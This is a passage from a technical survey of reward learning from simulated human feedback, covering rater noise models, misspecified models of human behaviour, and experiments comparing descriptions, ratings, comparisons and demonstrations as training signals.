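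| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing agents above the successful ones, so the failing agents had optimised the rewards they were trained on. In the feeding task, nearly all recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting it closer to the mouth. In the recordings, moving the spoon further also brought it closer, but the trained robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. Three more experts would probably not have helped, since they would also have approached from the front.

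Tien and colleagues used noisy actions instead of checkpoints, but this doesn't explain the failure, because noisy actions worked at least as well when they tried both methods on the reaching task. Performance also remained poor in a preliminary test where they added ten recordings of the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, labelled them correctly and continued training. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds from the reaching task helped a great deal, so coverage wasn't the only cause.

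HalfCheetah, which Metz and colleagues also used, was largely an exception. With all 52,326 pairs, the learned reward correctly scored the agent trained on the true reward above the one trained on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attributed this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, an input the reward model receives. Good results on HalfCheetah are therefore weak evidence that the same dataset design would work for a task like feeding.

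*PB²* (2025) makes variety a training goal instead of leaving it to the random seed. It trains a population of policies to visit states distinct enough for a classifier to tell which policy produced them, and collects preferences between segments from the whole population. Another policy only maximises the learned reward, so the data also include the behaviour that this reward currently encourages.

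## Making simulated raters err

In most of the experiments described so far, the simulated rater applies its rule without mistakes. Human raters misjudge close cases, press the wrong key and lose concentration, so experimenters add errors to simulated feedback to test whether a learning method still works. The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number, because two raters that are wrong equally often can harm learning to very different degrees.

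### A fixed error rate

The simplest method reverses each answer with a fixed probability ε. In B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, one simulated teacher gives the opposite of the correct preference 10% of the time.

Metz and colleagues trace the 10% rate to Christiano and colleagues, who used it differently. Their reward model assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a 5% error rate because half of random answers are right by chance. According to Lee and colleagues, the simulated raters in the Christiano experiments made no errors.

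The allowance is useful because the Bradley–Terry formula assigns almost no probability to an error on an easy pair. If the reward model gives the better segment a 99.99% chance of winning and the rater picks the other one, that answer adds 9.2 to the loss. With the allowance, the predicted probability of any answer stays above 5%, so no answer can add more than 3.

### Advisers with limited accuracy and availability

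In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) gave their simulated advisers two settings, accuracy and availability. Accuracy is the probability that a piece of advice is correct, and availability is the probability that the adviser gives advice at a given step. The agents were learning Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Some advisers judged the car's last action as good or bad, while others recommended its next action.

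| Adviser | Judging: accuracy | Judging: availability | Recommending: accuracy | Recommending: availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic | 48.5% | 26.9% | 94.9% | 47.3% |
| Pessimistic | 24.2% | 13.4% | 47.4% | 23.7% |

The realistic values come from a trial of twenty university students with no experience of machine learning, ten for each style of advice, reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022). After a five-minute introduction that included the best strategy, each student watched one car learn and had half a second per step to press a key. The gap in accuracy between the groups is far too large to be chance. The gap in availability is less certain (p = 0.11), and the researchers counted it as significant only because they had set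 the threshold at 0.1146.

The students knew the best strategy, yet their accuracy of 48.5% on a yes-or-no question was slightly worse than chance. The researchers suspect that many answers came too late. A recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for many steps. But a late judgement applies to a different action from the one the student meant, and an untrained car picks its actions largely at random. Consistent with this, wrong recommendations clustered around the states where the best action changes. The students who judged actions also favoured positive answers, which made up 66% of their judgements on average and at least 57% for every student.

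The simulated advisers reproduce the students' average accuracy but not these patterns, because their errors are equally likely in every state. Halving the accuracy for the pessimistic advisers also makes their advice worse than chance. If an adviser is right 24% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an agent that did the opposite would be right 76% of the time. Experiments with these advisers therefore test how an agent copes with misleading advice, which is different from advice from a less skilful person.

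### B-Pref's rater, term by term

The full rater by Lee and colleagues combines slips with four other human traits. It handles each pair of segments in this order:

1. If neither segment's summed reward reaches a threshold δ_skip, it skips the question, like a person who sees nothing good in either clip.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
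4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference.

In the third step, each segment's score is a weighted sum of its rewards instead of the plain one:

S = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ

The sum runs over the H steps of a segment, and γ models a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With γ = 0.9, the last step has a weight of 1, the step ten places earlier has a weight of 0.35, and the first of 50 steps has a weight of less than 0.01. Metz and colleagues discount in the opposite direction, so the opening steps count most in their ratings.

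The same β can produce an error-prone rater in one task and a nearly perfect one in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. A rater with β = 1 is wrong 27% of the time if the sums differ by 1, but almost never if they differ by 10. The effect of the skip threshold also depends on the rewards. Setting it to zero turns skipping off only if rewards are never negative. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, the algorithm as published would skip every question.

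Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, using β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, or a positive value for one of the thresholds. They tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, whether because of β or ε. Skipped questions and ties did not cause this problem, and with a four-legged robot they led to better results than the flawless teacher. Ties probably helped because they show when two segments have similar rewards, while a flawless teacher's answers show only which reward is higher. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher with a single failing may not resemble a real person, but experimenters can switch on several failings at once.

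### Noise in the underlying scores

Metz and colleagues perturbed the scores behind the feedback, instead of the answers themselves, to make the amount of error comparable across feedback types. They add Gaussian noise to each segment's return, with a standard deviation of η times the range of returns in the dataset, then recompute the preferences from the noisy returns. A preference flips only if the noise changes which segment has the higher return.

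Adding noise to the scores makes errors much more likely on close pairs than on clear ones. Suppose each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores has noise with a standard deviation of √2, so if the true scores differ by d, the preference flips with probability Φ(−d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

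| Difference between the true scores | Fixed rate, ε = 0.1 | Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 48% | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

If the returns in a dataset run from 0 to 100 and η is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The preference between returns of 40 and 50 then flips 24% of the time, compared with 0.2% for returns of 30 and 70.

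Metz and colleagues admit that this may underestimate human error, since people also press the wrong button or misunderstand the task. Such slips are about as likely on a clear pair as on a close one. Adding a 10% slip rate to the Gaussian noise would raise the error rate from 24% to 29% for the pair that is 1 apart, and from 0.2% to 10% for the pair that is 4 apart. Nearly all the errors on clear pairs would then be slips, which their scheme leaves out.

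The scheme also seems to make raters more consistent than people. If the program perturbs each return only once, as the description suggests, all preferences follow from one slightly wrong ranking, so the rater can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a rater with independent errors sometimes does. But a segment whose score is perturbed upward wins too many of its comparisons, and comparing it with more segments doesn't correct the error.

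For ratings, the program draws the noisy score from a distribution centred on the original score and cut off at 1 and 10, so that the result stays on the scale. (This is the appendix's version. The formula in the main text doesn't make sense, because it would add between 1 and 10 points to every rating.) For descriptions, the program perturbs the average reward of each cluster in the same way. Because of the cut-off, the same η causes less disturbance than it would with ordinary Gaussian noise, and Metz and colleagues estimate that it has to be about four times as large for the same effect.

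Demonstrations have no score to perturb, so the program adds noise to the recorded states and actions, in proportion to how much each varies in the dataset. Because it doesn't rerun the simulator with the altered actions, the states no longer follow from the actions, and a robot's foot may end up below the floor. A bad demonstration by a person is still physically possible. Metz and colleagues call the approach simplistic and encourage work on more human-like errors.

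### Errors that more data can't correct

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random errors. If a rater judges the same pair several times and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time with three answers and 0.9% with five. This works for any rater that is right more often than wrong on every pair, including one with Bradley–Terry noise. A reward model gets a similar benefit without repeated questions because it pools answers about similar behaviour.

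Systematic errors push the answers in the same direction. Suppose a rater with no random noise discounts earlier rewards by γ = 0.9 per step and compares two segments of 50 steps. One earned a single reward of 10 on its first step, and the other earned a single reward of 1 on its last. The weighted sums are 0.06 and 1, so the rater always picks the worse segment. Collecting more of these answers would only strengthen the learned preference for late rewards.

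Random errors can also permanently distort the learned reward if the learner's formula doesn't account for them. Suppose a learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 receives unlimited answers about one pair, 10% of them reversed. Its best fit is a predicted probability of 90%, which implies a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. The result is the same whether the true difference is 3 or 300, so the learner gets the order right but not the size of the difference.

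The truncated noise on ratings has a similar effect, because it can only lower a rating of 10 and only raise a rating of 1. With η = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 before truncation, and segments with a true rating of 10 receive 6.6 on average, while those with a true rating of 1 receive 4.4. The average gap between the best and worst segments therefore shrinks from 9 points to about 2, and collecting more ratings does not restore it.

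In one design by Bignold and colleagues, the simulated adviser advises on each state at most once, and the agent stores and reuses that advice. A single random mistake can then mislead the agent every time it returns to that state. To limit the damage, the agent follows stored advice with a probability of 80% at first and relies on it less in each later episode.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

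People may err more often on some kinds of behaviour than on others, for example when two clips look alike or an important object is barely visible. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated several such error patterns in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested them mainly on RIME, a learning method designed to detect wrong labels. RIME compares each label with the current reward model's prediction, keeps those that roughly agree, and reverses those that strongly disagree.

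RIME's approach suits a fixed error rate, which puts many errors on clear pairs. If the reward model gives A a 98% chance of winning, a label in favour of B stands out, but at 55% it is hardly more surprising than a label in favour of A. Li and colleagues' "margin" noise puts errors where they are hard to detect by reversing the labels of the pairs that the reward model currently scores as closest. A rater with Gaussian noise is still right at least half the time on close pairs, whereas margin noise makes every selected label wrong. The selection also changes as the reward model learns.

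The table gives the average return of agents trained with RIME when 30% of the labels were wrong, with the standard deviation over five runs. The maximum return in these tasks is 1,000.

| Noise | Labels most likely to be wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None in particular | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
| Distance | Pairs with similar states and actions | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |
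| Encoded distance | Pairs that are similar after a neural network compresses them | 663 ± 173 | 369 ± 163 | 230 ± 152 |
| Magnitude | Pairs that differ in the size of the forces on the joints | 625 ± 94 | 440 ± 86 | 216 ± 70 |
| Margin | Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
| Distance + margin | Pairs that score high on a mix of both | 369 ± 169 | 295 ± 132 | 156 ± 129 |
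| Encoded distance + margin | Pairs that score high on a mix of both | 267 ± 144 | 433 ± 181 | 150 ± 57 |
| Magnitude + margin | Pairs that score high on a mix of both | 338 ± 201 | 403 ± 50 | 130 ± 67 |
| Adversarial | Pairs for which the reward model finds the wrong answer plausible | 550 ± 157 | 408 ± 139 | 85 ± 34 |

Margin noise did the clearest damage with HalfCheetah, where agents at a 40% error rate averaged 309 with uniform noise but 2 with margin noise. With Walker, however, most structured errors at a 30% rate were easier to handle than uniform ones. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognise magnitude noise because the errors share a visible feature, and that errors on similar segments do little harm because such segments usually have similar rewards.

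They also report that with 10% wrong labels, structured noise led to lower returns than uniform noise in 83% of cases. These cases cover three tasks and eight kinds of noise, including adversarial noise, which requires knowing the true answers and so doesn't model a person. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, none of these differences exceeds two standard errors. The evidence that the structure of the noise matters comes from the higher error rates, mostly in HalfCheetah and Quadruped.

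Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect errors. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases with HalfCheetah, 63% with Walker and 56% with Quadruped. They took this as a sign that detecting errors may not help, but four equally good methods would each fail to come first in 75% of cases. By that standard, RIME did poorly with HalfCheetah but better than average with the other two robots.

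The error rate alone can be a poor guide to how much harm errors do. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compare images of a cart balancing a pole. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. An agent trained on its answers had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same rate of uniform errors. With a larger model that was wrong only 7% of the time, the agent did worse than with uniform errors (−158 compared with −22), though this comparison rests on a single run.

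### When the learner is wrong about the rater

No model of how a rater's answers depend on the reward fits people exactly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small mismatch between the assumed model and real behavior can distort the learned reward. They studied learning from demonstrations, in which the learner infers the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. They measured the mismatch by the KL divergence, which is zero when the assumed and true action probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

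Their worst-case result is that, for any task with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but who causes a large error in the learned reward. The squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates, so it is unbounded if the range of candidates is unbounded.

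The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only around the recorded actions. Suppose an action is any number between 0 and 1, and the dataset contains the single action 0.7. The demonstrator follows the model exactly, except that under one particular reward, actions within a tiny interval around 0.7 are vastly more likely. If the interval is small enough, the overall probabilities barely change, so the divergence is tiny. But the recorded action lies in that interval, so it is strong evidence for a reward to which the learner assigns low probability. No real person has a bias tailored to the recordings a researcher will later collect.

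Hong and colleagues then proved that such disasters can't happen, on average over datasets, if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases can't become more attractive again as it increases further. They give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition,

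average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strong the curvature is and the second average covers the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving the mismatch therefore halves the limit on the error.

The limit can be very loose. For a demonstrator who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

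2·n·R_max·|γ_model − γ_human| / [(1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_human)]

where n is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 720. By comparison, a person who always picks the same action has a divergence of only 1.4 from a model that picks among four at random.

The experimental results were more reassuring than this number. In grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated chance events or the value of distant rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all cases, small mismatches led to small errors in the reward.

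They also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these flights, treated it as the true human policy, and gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-optimal flying to this policy. The learned reward became steadily more accurate as the models got closer to the human policy, with no sudden failures. However, the learner had to find only one number, the position of the landing pad. A neural-network reward model has thousands of parameters and generally doesn't meet the concavity condition, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the experiments by Metz and colleagues.

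### When mistakes are informative

Perfect behaviour can hide what a person wants. In the room with the rug, crossing the rug earns 9 plus the reward for stepping on it, and going round earns 8.1. An optimal walker goes round whenever the rug's reward is below −0.9, so a learner watching the walker can't tell whether it is −1 or −4. A walker who chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 crosses the rug 48% of the time if the reward is −1 and 4% of the time if it is −4. After enough walks, a learner who knows the formula can tell the two rewards apart.

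Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that this also applies to biases that have nothing to do with random noise. They started from the standard equation for optimal values, in which the value of a state is the highest average of immediate reward plus discounted future value that any action offers. They then altered one part at a time:

- Replacing the best action with a random choice that favours better actions gives a noisy decision-maker.
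- Changing the probabilities of what happens next gives an optimist, a pessimist or someone who overestimates their control over chance.
- Transforming the rewards gives someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains.
- Looking only at the strongest reward along the way gives someone who ignores how long an experience lasts.
- Shortening the planning horizon or discounting more steeply gives a short-sighted person.

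They simulated such people in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate rewards each, and gave the learner the correct model of the bias. With enough data, the learner inferred the reward better from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour in at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion.

In a driving simulation, a learner inferred more about a driver's reward when the driver planned less far ahead. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. Guessing among the four candidate rewards gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The learner did almost no better than that with the driver who planned seven steps ahead, with a loss of 1.383, but its loss fell to 0.690 with the driver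 who planned three.

The benefit depends on the learner knowing about the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed ordinary random noise, its conclusions could be worse than its guess before it saw any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted but noisy concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

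These results don't contradict the guarantee by Hong and colleagues, which limits the damage from small mismatches, because mistaking a short-sighted person for a far-sighted one can be a large one. Chan and colleagues also scored the learner by the probability it gave to the true reward, a measure that heavily penalises confident errors. All their demonstrators were simulated, partly because researchers can't choose a real person's biases.

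### Options the rater never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the rater could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

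In simulated grid worlds, the harm depended on how the options the learner assumed differed from the person's real ones. If the best option was available to the person and on the learner's list, assuming too many options helped slightly and assuming too few hurt by the same amount, so these errors cancelled out on average. The results were worst when the best option was on the learner's list but unavailable to the person, and the person also had options that the list left out. The person's choice could then be the worst option on the list, and the learner inferred the opposite of the person's true goal. The average loss in return was 2.06 in such cases, compared with 0.23 when the list included everything the person could do. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner should assume too many options rather than too few.

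Comparisons of two clips largely avoid this problem because the learner knows which clips the rater saw. With demonstrations, the learner has to assume which movements the demonstrator could have chosen. Assuming that every movement the robot's controls allow was available is correct for a simulated demonstrator, since an expert policy can perform any of them, but wrong for a person with a joystick, who may be unable to perform the best movement or may never think of it.

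## What experiments with simulated feedback found

Metz and colleagues used their generators to test which kind of feedback trains the best agents. Descriptive feedback worked best in most of their environments, and it is also the kind that least resembles what a person would normally give.

### Descriptive feedback

A description assigns a reward to a type of situation instead of judging a piece of behaviour. To produce descriptions, Metz and colleagues pool all the state-action pairs in a dataset, up to 500,000 of them, and sort them into 10,000 clusters of similar pairs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For each cluster, the program averages the states, the actions and the ground-truth rewards. A label then amounts to "in a state like this, an action like this earns 4.2". For descriptive preferences, the program draws two clusters at random and prefers the one with the higher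 average reward. (One sentence in their appendix mentions averaging optimality gaps, but the pseudocode and the main text use rewards.)

Averaging makes the labels slightly inexact. If a cluster contained one push to the left and an equal push to the right, each with an effort penalty of 1, the average action would be no push, but its label would still be a penalty of 1. Such errors are probably small because the average cluster has at most 50 pairs.

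Metz and colleagues first tried to derive descriptions from an expert's value network by calculating which features of a state raised or lowered the network's estimate. They gave this up because the results were noisy, differed little between states and didn't cover actions.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

The ten environments were the six running, hopping and swimming robots, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and the three driving tasks. Each dataset held 10,000 segments or 10,000 clusters. Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch with the experts' training settings, replacing only the reward. They repeated this with five datasets and five random seeds. Because the reward model was frozen, no one corrected it when the new agent did something the dataset didn't contain.

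With error-free labels, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In others, notably Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than those trained with the ground-truth reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked best on Swimmer. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which Metz and colleagues see as a challenge to the common assumption that comparisons are best.

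The ranking of feedback types also depends on the reward model. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, where each label covered a single step, Metz and colleagues changed only the reward model, replacing single networks with small ensembles. Agents trained on comparisons and descriptions then matched an agent trained on the true reward, while those trained on ratings, demonstrations and corrections got worse. Each result averages only four runs.

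### A poor match to the true reward can still work

Metz and colleagues also measured how strongly each learned reward correlated with the ground-truth reward on data held back from training. For the running, hopping and swimming robots, the correlation was high for most kinds of feedback but lower for demonstrations and corrections, which come from imperfect experts.

These correlations hardly predicted how well agents performed. On Ant, learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the agents were mediocre. On Humanoid, correlations were lower than for the other robots, yet agents performed almost as well as the experts, especially those trained on demonstrations. On their project page, Metz and colleagues call this surprising.

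Both mismatches have plausible explanations. A learned reward can differ from the true one and still favour the same behaviour. In the maze, for example, a model that learned advantages would correlate poorly with the true reward but guide an agent perfectly. A model can also correlate well and guide an agent badly, because the correlation is averaged over recorded behaviour, while the agent seeks out whatever scores highest. The model may be accurate on nearly every recorded step but wrong in the few situations the agent ends up in, as with the feeding robot that moved its spoon past the person's mouth.

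### Which kinds of feedback tolerate errors

When Metz and colleagues added noise, the reward models' correlation with the true reward fell most for ratings and comparisons and least for descriptions. Correlations for demonstrations were low from the start and changed less. The agents were often less affected than the reward models. Noise strongly changed the results of descriptive feedback only on Swimmer, where it improved them. Results were more robust to noise on Hopper than on Swimmer. Metz and colleagues describe HalfCheetah as more susceptible to noise in the main text but as relatively robust in an appendix. These results rest on three runs per noise level.

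Moderate noise sometimes led to better agents, particularly with corrections, even though it made the reward model less accurate. Metz and colleagues suspect that it works like label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming overconfident. Noise mostly flips close pairs, so the model relies more on the clear ones. The datasets support this explanation, because near-ties were removed from the comparisons, while corrections were included whenever the expert beat the agent by any margin.

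Descriptions may be stable partly because of the form of their labels. Neighbouring clusters have similar true rewards, so a reward model that fits a smooth function through them averages out much of the random error. An error in a rating or comparison, by contrast, affects the learned reward of every step in the segment.

### Equal counts are not equal information

Metz and colleagues used 10,000 segments or clusters for each kind of feedback, but they didn't measure how much a reward model can learn from one label. A rough calculation from their definitions suggests that descriptions have a large advantage.

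| Label | What it covers | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two segments, up to 100 steps in all | At most 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | One segment, up to 50 steps | At most 3.3 bits |
| Description | One averaged state and action | About 10 bits, if the model can use 1,000 levels of reward |
| Descriptive preference | Two averaged states and actions | At most 1 bit |

The number of bits can't be the whole explanation, because descriptive preferences also did well and carry no more bits than comparisons. Labels also differ in how precisely they locate the reward. An answer about two 50-step segments doesn't show which of the 100 steps made the difference, while an answer about two clusters concerns only one situation per cluster.

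Suppose a robot's true reward is 2 × speed − 1 × effort, and the learner has to find the two weights. One description gives a reward of 1 for a speed of 1 and an effort of 1. Another gives 4 for a speed of 3 and an effort of 2. These are two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is the true reward. Now suppose the learner instead gets a comparison in which the preferred segment has a total speed of 100 and a total effort of 60, and the other has 80 and 50. The learner can conclude only that 20 units of speed are worth more than 10 units of effort. This means the weight on speed is more than half the weight on effort, which is true of infinitely many rewards.

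A description is also the only label with the same form as the reward model's output, a reward for one state and action. A rating covers 50 steps, so the model has to learn how to divide it among them, and discounting and binning have already removed some of its detail. Descriptions therefore beat comparisons partly because they give the model nearly the exact output it is trained to predict.

How much information a label provides also depends on how the learner interprets it. Metz and colleagues turned each demonstration into a single preference for it over random behaviour, which is usually easy to guess. A learner can instead treat every action in a demonstration as a choice over all the other actions available. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this in a small grid world with two kinds of square, and measured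 how large a range of rewards remained consistent with error-free feedback. After five queries of each feedback type, demonstrations left the smallest range and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always narrow the range more than unlimited feedback of the other three kinds. A demonstration shows that one walk is at least as good as every other walk from the same square, but it doesn't rank the others. In the room with the rug, a demonstration of walking around the rug wouldn't show whether crossing it is better than standing still. Comparisons can eventually rank every pair. This matches Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are best early on and comparisons are best later.

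The choice of queries also matters. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops clustered just before the agent entered the lava, while two random walks rarely differed in whether they touched it. Metz and colleagues also paired segments at random, so their results show only the value of random comparisons.

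A third influence is the simulated rater's reliability. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave simulated raters in grid worlds the same rationality coefficient β for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high β, but less informative at low β. One possible reason is that differences add up over a segment, while a demonstrator has to get each small choice right. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 0.1, a rater picks the better of two segments 88% of the time if their sums differ by 20, but the better of two actions only 52% of the time if their Q-values differ by 1.

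The results also changed in Metz and colleagues' own test with smaller datasets. All kinds of feedback performed worse, but comparisons declined relatively little, while ratings and descriptions declined noticeably. This may be partly because 1,000 comparisons cover up to 100,000 steps, while 1,000 descriptions cover only 1,000 points. The test also put descriptions at a disadvantage because Metz and colleagues drew a random sample of the 10,000 fine clusters instead of sorting all the data into fewer, coarser ones, which left most of the recorded behaviour without a nearby label. They acknowledge this and treat the result only as an indication.

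### Equal counts are not equal effort

A person can compare two short clips in a few seconds. Nobody has measured how long people would take to score 10,000 averaged states and actions, or tested whether they could. The average of several body positions may be a position that no robot can take, and a picture doesn't show the forces on the robot's joints.

To show that people could supply descriptive feedback, Metz and colleagues cite a method that asks for something easier. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, displayed states as points on a map, with similar states close together. The user hovers over points to see pictures of the robot, draws loops around groups that look about equally good, and ranks the groups. The program then treats every state in a higher group as better than every state in a lower one. With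 M groups of S states each, one ranking gives

M(M − 1)/2 × S²

comparisons. Five groups of 20 states, for instance, give 4,000, although many of these are nearly the same comparison.

Zhang and colleagues measured success by human time instead of the number of labels. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a fixed point, single comparisons took 3,345 seconds to reach their best result, and cluster rankings matched it in 1,330 seconds, about 2.5 times faster. When HalfCheetah had to stand on its head, single comparisons took 12,489 seconds and cluster rankings took 1,800, about 7 times faster.

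Most of this evidence comes from simulation too. The simulated user formed groups from the map and ranked them by true reward, and the researchers set its speed by timing real people for a few rounds. Real users trained agents in only two of the three tasks, three times each, with results similar to or better than the simulated user's. The competing method received error-free answers at three seconds each, which favoured it, but each comparison covered two single states instead of two clips. The experiment supports ranking groups of states as a fast kind of feedback, but it doesn't show that people can provide the numerical labels that worked so well in the experiments by Metz and colleagues.

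### Averaging the learned rewards

If different kinds of feedback have different weaknesses, combining them might help. Metz and colleagues tried this by training six reward models separately and averaging their predictions. Since the models' outputs can have very different scales, the program first subtracts each model's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation. In a second version, models count for less where their own sub-networks disagree:

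r = Σ (μᵢ/σᵢ) / Σ (1/σᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the prediction from feedback of kind i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation among its sub-networks.

The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on HalfCheetah and clearly beat the average of all six kinds. On Walker2d, it did no better than that average and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues suggest that disagreement among sub-networks may be a poor measure of uncertainty.

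Leaving out weak kinds of feedback may matter more than weighting them. In the preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, corrections did worst of the kinds used alone. Every pair without corrections did better than either kind alone, while a combination of four kinds that included corrections did relatively poorly.

### Inferring one reward from four kinds of feedback

The basic flaw in averaging is that it counts a model's prediction even when the model has no relevant information. Suppose the demonstrations never go near a certain rug. The model trained on them has no information about the rug and predicts a reward of 0, while the model trained on comparisons correctly predicts −4. The average is −2, even though the demonstrations contained no evidence against −4.

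Baur and colleagues avoid this in MAVRL by inferring a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. A neural network outputs a mean reward and a variance for each state and action, with the variance representing uncertainty. In each round of training, the program draws rewards from these distributions and calculates how probable the recorded feedback would be given those rewards, using a separate formula for each kind of feedback. In the example, the demonstrations would be about equally probable whatever the reward on the rug, so that reward would be inferred from the comparisons.

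In outline, training maximises

Σₘ E[log pₘ(feedback | R, Q)] − λ₁ KL(q ‖ prior) + λ₂ C

The first term adds up the log-probabilities of the four kinds of feedback, indexed by m. The second keeps the learned distribution q close to a starting assumption that every reward is around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The third uses a second network, which estimates the Q-values that the formulas for demonstrations and stops require. A reward should equal Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), and C is higher when the two networks agree on this. Without the second network, the program would have to solve the task again for every candidate reward.

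Baur and colleagues emphasise that nobody has to choose a weight for each kind of feedback. However, the rater's assumed reliability, β, has much the same effect as a weight. In the formula for demonstrations, one odd action shifts the learned reward a great deal if β is high and hardly at all if it is low. The method replaces an arbitrary weight with a quantity that researchers could in principle measure.

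On a 10 × 10 grid with traps, the four kinds of feedback left different gaps. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could overrate squares that agents often passed through. Ratings identified the goal but not much around it, and stops marked the bad areas without showing where to go.

The table shows average returns over ten runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100. Baur and colleagues report averaging for only four tasks.

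| Task | Best single kind | All four, separate models averaged | All four, MAVRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 99.7 | – | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 100.0 | – | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

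Averaging separate models did worse than the best single kind of feedback in all four tasks. Joint inference beat averaging in every task, though only narrowly on the grid with sparse rewards. It didn't always beat the best single kind of feedback. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone produced agents that outperformed the one trained on the true reward, and adding the other three kinds made the result worse.

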